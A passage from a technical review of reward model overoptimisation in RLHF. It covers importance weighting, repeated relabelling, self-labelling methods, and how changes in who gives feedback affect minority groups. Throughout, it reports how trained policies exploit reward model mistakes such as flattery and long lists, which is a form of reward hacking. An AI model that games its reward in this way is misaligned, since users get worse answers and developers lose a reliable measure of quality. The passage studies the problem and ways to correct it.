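The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) credits Gao and colleagues with showing that the gap between the reward model's score and real quality grows predictably as optimisation continues. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) studied this effect in a toy problem where the responses are points on a plane and the true reward is known. Their small reward model accurately ranked pairs from the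 initial policy. As the policy changed, the model's accuracy on the policy's current output dropped quickly, and the true reward rose, then fell.

A second symptom is that the reward model's scores move closer together as the policy trains. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts at several points in training and found that the differences in score varied less and less. They interpret this as the reward model losing its ability to tell responses apart. That may be right, but a trained policy also writes less varied responses, which even an accurate reward model would score more closely.

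### Why more old data may not help

Labelling far more responses from the original policy would help with rare mistakes like the flattering openings, but Ackermann and colleagues argue that some error would remain even with unlimited data.

Let $L_{\pi}(\theta)$ be the average Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on pairs written by policy $\pi$. Ordinary training uses pairs from the original policy $\pi_1$, so with unlimited data its loss approaches that of $\theta^\circ$, the best fit for $\pi_1$. By step $i$ the policy has become $\pi_i$, and the best fit for its responses is $\theta^*$. By definition,

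$$L_{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ)\;\ge\;L_{\pi_i}(\theta^*).$$

If some setting of the parameters matched human preferences everywhere, it would be the best fit for both policies and the two sides would be equal. The argument therefore requires the reward model to be misspecified, meaning that no parameter setting is right everywhere. Statisticians call this covariate shift under misspecification, because the inputs change while the rule linking them to labels stays the same, and the model is too simple to capture the whole rule.

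For example, suppose people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, and a very simple reward model can only learn "longer is better" or "shorter is better". Trained on answers of 50 to 250 words, it learns "longer is better", which is correct for every pair in its training data. Training on a million more such pairs would not change the rule. Once the policy writes 400-word answers, "shorter is better" becomes the better of the two rules.

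Real reward models are far more flexible, so it is unclear how much of their error comes from misspecification. Some misspecification is nearly certain because, for instance, no single score can represent circular preferences. But sparse data in rarely visited regions could cause the same decline in accuracy.

Ackermann and colleagues' remedy is importance weighting, which reuses the old labelled pairs but counts each one according to how likely the new policy would be to produce it. The weight of a pair is

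$$w(x,y_w,y_l)=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}.$$

With these weights, the average loss on old pairs equals the loss on new ones in expectation. The full ratio also contains the probability of the prompt and the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$, but both cancel because the method assumes that neither has changed. Importance weighting therefore corrects only response shift. If users ask new things, preferences change or the annotators change, these probabilities no longer cancel.

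The cost is noise. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the weighted fit $\tilde\theta$ satisfies

$$L_{\pi_i}(\tilde\theta)-L_{\pi_i}(\theta^*)\;\le\;4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N+W C\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $W$ the largest weight, $C$ the largest possible loss on a pair, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ a measure of how flexible the reward model is. If $W$ doubles, keeping the last term constant takes four times as many pairs. And $W$ can be enormous for text. If the new policy makes each word-piece of two 50-piece responses just 10% more likely, the weight of the pair is about 13,800.

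In the main language experiments, the team therefore flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. A weight of 13,800 becomes about 1.01, so the old pairs count almost equally when the reward model is retrained.

The method still raised the policy's win rate against reference summaries of Reddit posts, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. Over three runs, standard training gave a 1-billion-parameter policy a win rate of 62.9%, compared with 71.4% after one correction of the reward model and 73.6% after two. Total training time rose from 549 to 653 minutes. The gains on a chatbot task were smaller, at about 3 to 4 points.

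But it is doubtful that the weights explain much of this. After each correction the team also moved the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy, and a separate set of single runs tested that change by itself:

| Training method | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | 59.6% |
| Old reward model, new reference point | 67.5% |
| Reward model corrected once, new reference point | 68.6% |
| Reward model corrected twice, new reference point | 71.7% |

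Moving the reference point produced 7.9 of the 9 points gained at the first correction. Flattening the weights less, with powers up to 0.03, did no better. The tests also lack a reward model retrained with exactly equal weights, which would show whether the weighting matters. The covariate-shift argument is theoretically sound, but these experiments are weak evidence that covariate shift accounts for most overoptimisation in practice.

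### Four rounds with a simulated judge

The more direct remedy is to collect new labels on new responses. Wolf and colleagues ran the most systematic test of this. They used small models so that they could repeat each experiment, and ran most configurations with eight random seeds. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human labellers and judged the final quality. In each of four rounds, it labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts.

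In the first round, the policy overoptimised so much that the judge's average score for its responses fell below zero once its KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. After four rounds of retraining, scores stayed positive even beyond that divergence, provided the policy restarted from the original model in each round. The gap between the small reward model's scores and the judge's scores also narrowed with each round.

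Most of the improvement came early, and gains flattened after about three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round under every method. Average scores understated the problem, because the full distributions of scores still diverged when the policy moved far from its starting point, as measured by maximum mean discrepancy.

Training on all the pairs collected so far worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Most of this advantage probably comes from having more data, rather than from information found only in the older pairs. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had four batches to learn from, while the others had one. Training on a sample the size of one batch, drawn evenly from every round, worked only slightly better than training on the newest batch alone. This explanation also fits earlier findings that larger training sets reduce overoptimisation.

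Pooling requires more and more resources, so Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights. With 70-million-parameter models, none of these methods clearly beat using the latest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, using the average or lowest score came close to the pooled result by the fourth round. Both methods require running every past reward model during policy training.

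The starting policy also mattered. Restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable option, though it discards whatever the policy had learned. When each policy continued from the last one, it overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average score from the judge never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model was retrained on the policy's latest responses. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to long optimisation, which leaves the policy writing nearly the same thing every time, so training has little to select from. Starting partway between the old and new policies improved the average score steadily, but the worst runs still did not recover.

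A developer can therefore repair a reward model and still have a damaged policy. Keeping an earlier copy of the policy is an easy precaution.

The experiment used models thousands of times smaller than those in use in 2026, so the pattern may not hold at that scale. However, Gao and colleagues found that the policy's size did not change the shape of the overoptimisation curve, which is some reason to expect the pattern to carry over. The flattening after three rounds may also be specific to batches of this size and to a fixed source of prompts.

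### Adapting without new labels

Labels are slow and expensive to collect, and several methods try to manage without new ones. They differ in what they use instead.

MetaRM uses the old labelled pairs and unlabelled responses from the latest policy. Each training step first moves the reward model's parameters slightly in the direction that spreads the scores of the new responses further apart. It then computes, at those changed parameters, the update that reduces the ordinary loss on the old pairs, and applies that update to the original parameters. In effect, an old pair counts for more if learning from it also helps to separate the new responses.

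Dou and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and had both people and GPT-4 judge the results. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the trained policy to the one it started from, with ties counted separately.

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness | 48 | 63 | 72 | 68 | – |
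| Helpfulness | 44 | 65 | 69 | 65 | – |
| Summaries | 54 | 57 | 63 | 77 | 69 |

Performance on every task peaks in the third or fourth round and then declines. The team used the best round when comparing MetaRM with other methods, which slightly favors MetaRM. The decline is unsurprising, because the first part of each step spreads the scores of new responses apart without ensuring that they are in the right order. A reward model that confidently ranked those responses backwards would also satisfy it.

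DIAL, the method in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025), uses the same two inputs differently. It adds a second output to the reward model, the critic, which learns to predict from the model's internal representations whether a text comes from the old labelled data or the new unlabelled data. The rest of the model learns to make the two indistinguishable, while the ordinary loss keeps preferred and rejected responses apart on the old data. If this works, the boundary between good and bad responses also applies to the new data.

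Wu and Choudhury tested this under response shift by training a 2-billion-parameter policy on 227 questions that sound dangerous but may be harmless, such as how to kill a Python process. After each pass through the questions, they adapted the reward model to the policy's latest answers. Compared with a policy trained on a fixed reward model, this policy learned faster when to comply and when to refuse, and it did better on held-out questions. The task is narrow and has a clear right answer, so the result gives little evidence about matters of taste.

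The broader tests measure transfer between kinds of text. A reward model trained on English Reddit answers and adapted with unlabelled Korean, Thai and Chinese translations reached an average accuracy of 66.1%, compared with 62.1% without adaptation. For transfer from formal prose to ordinary internet writing, adaptation raised accuracy from 67.1% to 70.3%. The method looks promising for people whose language or style is rare in the labelled data. But the translated pairs kept their original labels, so the test assumes that Korean speakers prefer the same answers as English-speaking Reddit users, and the method cannot detect differences in preference between groups.

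Matching the representations can also go wrong without the training loss showing it. Wu and Choudhury give the example of picking the odd one out in a list. If the labelled lists contain fruit with one vegetable and the new lists contain vegetables with one fruit, the model can line up fruit with vegetables and learn "choose whatever isn't fruit". It then does perfectly on the old lists and fails on the new ones. They also warn that training against a critic can be unstable.

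Other methods let the reward model label new responses itself. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, which feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model and updates a small part of the reward model at every training step. For each prompt, R2M treats the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Adding it to a standard algorithm raised win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 points on a chatbot benchmark and by 6.3 points on summaries, with little extra computation. The danger is that a reward model that overrates flattery would label flattering responses as preferred and then train on those labels.

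*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAVE, a method that tries to make such self-labelling safer. A second output predicts the average score for each prompt. SAVE labels responses that score well above that average as good and those well below it as bad, and ignores those near it, especially early in training. It needs only prompts, a policy and an existing reward model. A 3-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3% when a 4-billion-parameter policy supplied the responses.

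The tests of simpler variants are more informative than this small gain. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, as R2M does, left average accuracy almost unchanged at 76.1%. Replacing the learned average with the actual average score of the sampled responses cut accuracy to 68.6%. A seemingly minor choice in how self-labelling is done can therefore turn a slight gain in accuracy into a large loss.

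SAVE's benefit to the policy is also uneven. When the reward model and a 3-billion-parameter policy trained together, the policy's raw win rate on a chatbot benchmark fell from 24.4% to 21.6%, although its length-adjusted win rate rose. Using the finished reward model to train a new policy improved both win rates. All six accuracy benchmarks are fixed, so they don't directly measure accuracy on the policy's latest responses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that studies of human preferences would provide stronger evidence, especially for subjective or culturally sensitive requests.

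These methods can extend a reward model's existing training to unfamiliar text, but when the model scores that text wrongly, more unlabelled text doesn't correct it. The flattery example needed several hundred new judgements about flattering responses, which none of these methods can supply.

### Getting more from each new label

If new labels are unavoidable, it makes sense to collect them where they teach the most. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four schedules at Google DeepMind, using a 9-billion-parameter policy and up to 200,000 prompts:

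- Offline training collects every label on responses from the original policy, then trains once.
- Periodic training collects 25,600 labels at a time on responses from the latest policy. Each time it retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points on everything collected so far.
- Online training updates both models after every 64 labels.
- Information-directed exploration does the same but chooses which responses to compare. It adds 100 small scoring heads to the reward model, samples 16 responses to each prompt and requests a label for the pair on which the heads disagree most.

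All three alternatives beat offline training. Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. The team projects a thousandfold gain in label efficiency at one million labels, but that projection extends a fitted curve well beyond the data.

Continuous updating can also fail. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. The team could delay the collapse with smaller updates or go back to an earlier policy, but both reduced performance. They instead added a small positive number to every training signal. Normally, a response's signal is its predicted probability of winning minus one half, so the signals for the two responses in a pair add up to zero (for example, +0.1 and −0.1). With the addition, training encourages responses slightly more than it discourages them. This prevented the collapse in their experiments,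 though they offer little explanation of why.

The main weakness is again the judge, because the reward model that decided which policy won also supplied all the labels. That model was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, so the savings are only in learning its preferences. Asghari and colleagues did not test the method with real annotators, who are less consistent.

### Does accuracy recover equally for everyone?

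These experiments can't answer that question, because most of them have only one judge. Ackermann and colleagues always labelled the response with the higher score as preferred, so their data contain no disagreement. Asghari and colleagues drew each label at random according to the judge's predicted probability, which adds disagreement but gives every simulated annotator the same probabilities. Dou and colleagues used human judges but reported only combined results. Wolf and colleagues report that the gap to the judge narrowed, but they had no second group for whom it might have widened.

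Recovery may be unequal, although the reasons for suspecting this are all inferences. A policy exploits particular mistakes in the reward model, and a mistake may affect only some people. If the reward model overrates long numbered lists and the policy writes more of them, responses become much worse for readers who find lists hard to follow but no worse for readers who like them. If the readers who struggle with lists supply few of the new labels, retraining may not correct the mistake for them.

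Self-labelling could also increase dialect bias. The dialect audit by Mire and colleagues found that all 17 reward models scored replies in mainstream English above replies in African American Language. If such a model labelled its own training data, it would more often label replies in the dialect as bad examples, and each update could widen the margin. Information-directed exploration could also miss a disagreement between groups. If all its scoring heads predict that 70% of people prefer one response, the method would stop collecting labels for that kind of pair, even if nearly everyone in a smaller group prefers the other response.

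A group-level version of Wolf and colleagues' experiment would need at least two judges with different preferences, each representing a group, or real annotators who say which group they belong to. The prompts, each judge's preferences and each group's share of the labels should stay the same in every round, so that only the responses change. For each group, the researchers would measure accuracy three times per round: on the old policy's responses, on the new policy's responses before retraining, and on the same new responses after retraining.

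Here is what one round might look like, with invented figures and 80% of the test pairs from group A:

| Reward model's accuracy | Group A | Group B | Average | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old responses | 75% | 70% | 74.0% | 5 points |
| New responses, before retraining | 65% | 58% | 63.6% | 7 points |
| New responses, after retraining | 74% | 61% | 71.4% | 13 points |

Retraining restores most of the lost average accuracy, but much less of Group B's. Group A regains 9 of the 10 points it lost and Group B regains 3 of 12, so the gap between the groups is wider than before the policy changed. A developer who looked only at the average column would miss this and consider the retraining a success.

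The researchers would also have to re-estimate agreement within each group in every round, because people agree less when the new policy writes two nearly identical answers. This lower agreement could explain part of group B's shortfall. Finally, each group's judge should rate the policy itself, since Wolf and colleagues found that a policy can stay bad after its reward model has improved.

PRISM, the data set used in the audit by Li and colleagues, could help build such judges. But its smaller groups have few members, so a judge trained on their ratings might be least reliable for the people whose treatment is most in doubt. For those groups, the experiment would probably need real people in every round.

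## How the mix of people giving feedback shapes each retrained model

In the experiments above, the policy changed while the judge stayed the same. In production, the people who supply the labels also change, and even a small shift in their mix can affect the retrained model without anyone changing their mind.

Suppose group A supplies 90% of the labels and group B supplies 10%. Members of A prefer style S in 80% of pairs, and members of B prefer it in 20%. Of the pooled labels, 74% favour S, and the best-fitting margin is about 1.05. In the next round, B supplies only 5% of the labels. The share favouring S rises to 77%, and the margin rises to about 1.21.

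The reward model ranks S first in both rounds, so it agrees with A 80% of the time and with B 20% of the time, and the group accuracy gap stays at 60 points. But the policy still changes: with $\beta=0.5$ and a reference policy that uses S half the time, the best policy's use of S rises from about 89% to 92%. The other style, which most of group B prefers, falls from 11% of responses to 8%, a drop of about a quarter that no accuracy test would detect.

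### Pooling preferences that conflict

The pooled rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by how many labels each group supplies. With two groups, the gap between the pooled rate and one group's rate equals the difference between the two groups' rates multiplied by the other group's share of the labels. In the example, the groups' rates differ by 60 points, so the pooled rate is 54 points from B's rate when B supplies 10% of the labels (60 × 0.9) and 57 points from it when B supplies 5%.

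Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model trained on pooled labels must differ from the model that would suit a particular group, even with unlimited labels from the same mix of people. The minimum difference grows as the group's share shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive.

Accuracy changes more abruptly than the margin. In the example, each group's accuracy stays the same until B supplies half of the labels, when the ranking flips and the two groups' accuracies swap. If B chose S in only 5% of pairs, the ranking would flip when B supplied 40% of the labels. A group whose members agree has more influence per label than a group that is split.

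Chakraborty and colleagues also tested this with two groups of annotators simulated by GPT-4. They varied how many annotators came from each group and trained one reward model on each mix. The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the accuracy a developer would see if the test data had the same mix as the training data.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Average in that mix |
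| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

The minority's accuracy falls by 28 points from the first row to the last, while the average hardly changes. Most of the fall comes at the first step, from equal numbers to 2:1. This fits a ranking that flips and suggests that changes in the mix matter most when the groups are nearly equal in size.

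The policies showed a similar pattern on three data sets. When the groups were the same size, the trained policy beat the starting model in 52 to 54% of comparisons judged by the minority's preferences. When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the trained policy won only 45 to 46%, so the minority would have been better off without the training. The majority gained almost nothing in return. GPT-4 was the judge and the test had only 50 prompts, so the individual figures are rough, but the direction was the same on all three data sets.

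With three or more kinds of response, the outcome also depends on which ones people compare. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three people rank blue first, then red, then green. If everyone compares every pair, red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2. Standard reward model training then ranks the colours by total wins, which voting theorists call the Borda count, and puts red on top even though three of the five people like blue best.

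If the policy stops producing green, only red and blue are left to compare, and blue wins by 3 to 2. This response shift reverses which group gets its favourite, even though the five people and their views are the same. Contributors could also exploit this. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that people who understand the rule can influence the outcome by choosing which comparisons to supply.

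The reversal is not inevitable, though. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

### When badly served users leave

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models what happens when a group's share of the data depends on how well the system serves that group. In the model, users whom the system serves badly leave, so their group supplies less data, and the next version serves the group's remaining members even worse.

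Let $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ be the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, and $R_k(\theta^{(t)})$ their average loss under the current model. A fraction $\nu(R_k)$ of them stay, which is smaller when the loss is larger, and $b_k$ new users arrive. Then

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big)+b_k,\qquad \alpha_k^{(t+1)}=\frac{\lambda_k^{(t+1)}}{\sum_j\lambda_j^{(t+1)}},$$

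where $\alpha_k$ is the group's share of the data. Each retraining chooses the model with the lowest average loss over the current users.

If the retention rates hold steady, a group's size settles at $b_k/(1-\nu_k)$. For example, if B makes up 10% of new users and 25% of B's members leave each round, compared with 15% of A's, B's share settles at 6.25%. In the earlier example, the policy's use of S would rise from 89% to about 91% and stay there.

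The loop can also run away, because retraining on a new mix changes the retention rates themselves. A set of group sizes that reproduces itself from round to round is called a fixed point. It is stable if small disturbances fade, which requires every eigenvalue of the update's Jacobian (the matrix of its derivatives) to be smaller than 1 in size. For $K$ groups with equal sizes and equal losses, a fixed point is unstable if

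$$\nu(R)+\frac{|\nu'(R)|}{K}\,\rho>1.$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\nabla L\,H^{-1}\nabla L^{\top}$, where $\nabla L$ contains the gradients of the groups' losses and $H$ is the Hessian (the second derivatives) of the average loss. This eigenvalue measures how much retraining on a slightly different mix shifts loss from one group to another. The left-hand side is the factor by which a small imbalance grows each round.

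Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate the condition with a model that outputs a single number. One group wants +1, the other wants −1, the loss is the squared distance, and a fraction $e^{-R}$ of users stay. With equal groups the best output is 0 and everyone's loss is 1. Here is one round after a small disturbance:

1. The first group is 1% larger than usual and the second 1% smaller, so retraining moves the output to 0.01.
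2. The first group's loss falls to about 0.98, and its retention rises by about 2%. The opposite happens to the second group.
3. Among those who stay, the first group is now about 3% larger than usual, because it was already 1% larger.
4. Only 37% of users stay, and new users arrive in equal numbers, so the overall imbalance is about 1.1%.

The imbalance grows by about 10% per round and is ten times as large after roughly 23 rounds. Eventually the model serves one group perfectly and ignores the other. If losses had half as much influence on whether people leave, the imbalance would shrink by about 26% per round.

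In a simulated classification task, two groups began with equal numbers and similarly high accuracy. With ordinary retraining, one group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs. A reward model retrained every week would take almost six years to reach 300 rounds, so the collapse may happen too slowly to matter for some products.

The model also predates the use of reward models in chatbots and fits them imperfectly. It assumes that a system's users supply its training data. Paid annotators don't stop working because they dislike a chatbot's style, so the loop applies mainly to feedback from users. Even then, unhappy users may complain before they leave. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that later messages in a chat often contain negative feedback and rarely contain positive feedback. If a developer learns from complaints, a badly served group could supply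 more data for a while.

*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) argues that a fairness rule maintains a group's share only if it targets what makes people leave. For example, equalising false rejections works better when false rejections drive people away. In another scenario, however, none of the four rules tested could keep the groups represented. *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models* (2023) assumes that users who left may occasionally return, and treats keeping every group as a control problem.

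Competition between services also changes the outcome. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022), users move between several services, and in every stable outcome each group uses a single service. This is better for users than having one service that neglects a minority. But the service that a group leaves still loses that group's data, so any members who stay could be worse off. All three works concern other kinds of learning system, so it is still an inference that reward models have a retention loop.

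### Protecting a group without knowing who is in it

Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a remedy for developers who don't know which group each user belongs to. Instead of the average loss, the developer minimises the worst average loss over all moderate reweightings of the data:

$$R_{\mathrm{dro}}(\theta;r)=\sup_{Q:\,D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta;Z)\big],\qquad r=\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}}-1\Big)^2.$$

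In this approach, called distributionally robust optimisation, $P$ is the distribution of the data, $Q$ is a reweighted version of it, and the chi-square divergence $D_{\chi^2}$ measures how far apart they are. The developer chooses $\alpha_{\min}$, the smallest share of users a group can make up and still be protected.

This works because $r$ is large enough to allow reweightings that put all the weight on any one group with a share of at least $\alpha_{\min}$. The worst-case loss is therefore at least as high as the loss of any such group, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on all their losses. In practice, training minimises the average of $\max(\ell-\eta,0)^2$, which ignores examples with a loss below the threshold $\eta$ and gives heavy weight to those far above it. In the simulated task, this kept accuracy at about 80%, whereas accuracy had collapsed under ordinary retraining.

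The autocomplete experiment tested the idea with people. The team trained simple next-word predictors on tweets in African American English and standard American English, with 10, 40, 50, 60 or 90% of the tweets in African American English. They trained an ordinary version and a robust version on each mix. Each crowdworker retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects with help from one predictor, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the system again. Each combination of mix, version and dialect had 50 workers, for a total of 1,000.

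The team then fed these answers into the retention equation to simulate repeated retraining. Robust training raised the median satisfaction of users of African American English from 3.7 to 4.0 and their retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with a slight decrease for standard English. Workers' comments suggested that they valued correct completions of slang more than correct completions of common words.

This is useful evidence that the data mix affects satisfaction, but weaker evidence for the loop, because nobody left and no system was retrained on the users who remained. The workers also typed in an assigned dialect, which they may not have spoken.

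When applied to preference labels, the objective can also give extra weight to mistakes as well as to a minority's preferences. In the opening example, the high-loss labels are the 26% that go against style S. Group A, the majority, supplies 18 of those 26 points, and group B supplies 8. Giving these labels extra weight would shrink the margin and make the policy's styles more even, which would help B. But it would change the policy in the same way if B did not exist and A's dissenting labels were mistakes. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that bad data can look just like a minority group.

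### Who gives the feedback

Most RLHF labels come from paid annotators. The team that built InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, said its labellers did not represent everyone who would use or be affected by its models, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. Developers seldom publish how the workforce or its instructions change between rounds, so the usual size of these changes is unknown.

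Users who rate responses are a small and self-selected group. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a chat assistant for software developers for nine weeks. They used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%). These ratings came from about 120 of 6,300 conversations, so at most a third of the users rated anything. Inferring satisfaction from what users typed next covered 67% of conversations. Switching to that method would greatly change whose opinions count, and would exclude anyone who asks one question and leaves.

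The timing of feedback can also vary by platform. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* examined two chat collections and found that feedback was concentrated in later turns in one and spread more evenly in the other. A rule that extracts feedback well from one user population may therefore miss much of it in another.

Feedback also comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots and vote. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how prompts from the site reach the companies whose models compete there. In its experiments, using more Arena data in supervised fine-tuning raised a model's win rate on a related benchmark. The experiments did not train reward models, but they show how the interests of one website's visitors can influence a model.

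Developers could recruit a balanced pool instead. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 people to compare 28 models, with quotas for 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity, politics and location. Even this pool covers only the United Kingdom and the United States.

A balanced pool also needs enough labels per item. If 10% of annotators belong to a minority and the assignment is random, 73% of items with three annotators have nobody from the minority, and 21% of items with 15 annotators still have nobody. Simulations in *NUTMEG* (2025) needed more annotations per item to recover the opinions of smaller groups. Balanced pools are useful for checking models too. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) used a demographically balanced data set to compare language models with ten groups of annotators on content moderation, and found demographic mismatches across models and tasks.

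### How much the people and the instructions matter

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, come closest to showing what happens when one pool of raters replaces another. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to gender-related prompts. They then fine-tuned seven language models on equal amounts of feedback from different groups, training directly on the preferences without a separate reward model.

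Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The difference between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was 4.6 points. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. These figures compare pools made up entirely of one group, so replacing a few percent of the raters would probably have a much smaller effect.

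GPT-4o-mini scored the finished models, and its scores may match some groups' judgments more closely than others', so the results don't show that some groups give better feedback. Black participants had rated the same responses as more emotionally aware than White participants had. If Black participants had also judged the finished models, the difference might have shrunk or reversed.

Changes in how people rate had effects at least as large. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 19.8 points for yes-or-no ratings. The treatment of disagreement mattered even more:

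| How the training data handled disagreement | Reduction in toxicity (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Keep every rating | 24.2 |
| Average the ratings | 22.9 |
| Majority vote | 15.8 |
| First rater only | 14.6 |
| Only unanimous ratings | 3.9 |

Some of the difference between the rules for combining ratings reflects the amount of data. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so a rule that requires unanimity would leave only about 260 of the 1,761. But averaging and majority voting start from the same ratings, and averaging did 7 points better, probably because a majority vote discards how strongly the minority objected. Changing the rating form between rounds could therefore change the model as much as hiring different raters.

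Raters' working conditions may also affect reward models. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) puts forward, as a hypothesis to audit, that changes in a rater's state during annotation systematically distort labels and that reward models learn the distortion. If so, the effect of longer shifts could look like a change in raters' preferences.

### When people change their minds

Measuring preference drift requires asking the same people again. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did this with 404 people in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 choices about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the choices came up repeatedly, with the details in a different order each time.

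On average, people changed their answer to a repeated choice 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult. The researchers also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session. Agreement between one person's models declined only weakly with the time between sessions (rank correlation of −0.12). This suggests that much of the inconsistency was noise, though two weeks is a short time for a moral view to change.

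For the people whose kidney allocation choices were least consistent, a model trained on their own choices had an error rate 16 points higher than similar models had for the most consistent people. In three of four tests, its errors also increased with the number of choices made since training. A group with many such people would have lower accuracy under any reward model, and retraining more often would reduce only the errors caused by real changes in their preferences. The exact rates may not apply to judgments of chatbot style, which are very different from decisions about kidney allocation.

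Removing careless annotators would probably not eliminate the noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency varied gradually across annotators, with no separate cluster of bad ones.

People may also change their minds when they see how advice turns out. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that ratings given during a conversation miss this. This is a concern because *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of Anthropic's Claude gave favourable ratings to conversations that risked undermining their own judgement or control. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody asked the users again later.

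*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Chatbot Arena to look for change over longer periods. Many chatbots on the site are fixed versions, and visitors judge them over many months without knowing which is which. The paper argues that people's standards have risen, but the visitors also change, so harsher judgments could come from new voters rather than from people changing their minds. Higher standards also may not affect a reward model trained on pairs, because people who become stricter about both responses may still prefer the same one.

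### Giving recent labels more weight

If preferences do drift, old labels mislead. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, address this with a Bradley-Terry model whose scores depend on time. To estimate the scores at the current time $T$, they minimise

$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i},T)-r(x_i,y_{l,i},T)\big),$$

where $t_i$ is the time of label $i$ and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. A label's weight falls by the factor $\gamma$ with each time step. Their method, non-stationary DPO, applies the same weights when it trains a policy directly on preference pairs.

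Their theory recommends $\gamma=1-\sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters in a simplified linear model and $B_T$ is an upper limit on how far the true preferences have moved. More drift therefore calls for faster forgetting, but the guarantee assumes that the developer knows $B_T$, which is uncertain in practice. Drift also slows learning. The error bound shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ instead of the usual $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of 4.

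The tests used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and artificial drift. In one test, the labels came from one reward model until a set time, then from another. When most labels flipped and the change was recent, weighting improved accuracy by up to 20 points. Without drift, weighting matched ordinary training.

Another test, more relevant to fairness, gradually shifted the labels from survey opinions in the United States to those in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Recency weighting raised accuracy on the final country's opinions from around 55% to above 60%. This is a feedback-pool shift, since the labels came from different people rather than from people who had changed their minds, yet the method treats the first country's preferences as out of date. If a company moves its annotation work to another country while its users stay the same, recency weighting would discard the old annotators' views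 faster than ordinary pooling does.

Faster forgetting also leaves less data to learn from. Suppose a group supplies $n$ pairs per round and the weights fall by a factor $g$ each round. After many rounds, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{\big(n\sum_i g^i\big)^2}{n\sum_i g^{2i}}=n\,\frac{1+g}{1-g}.$$

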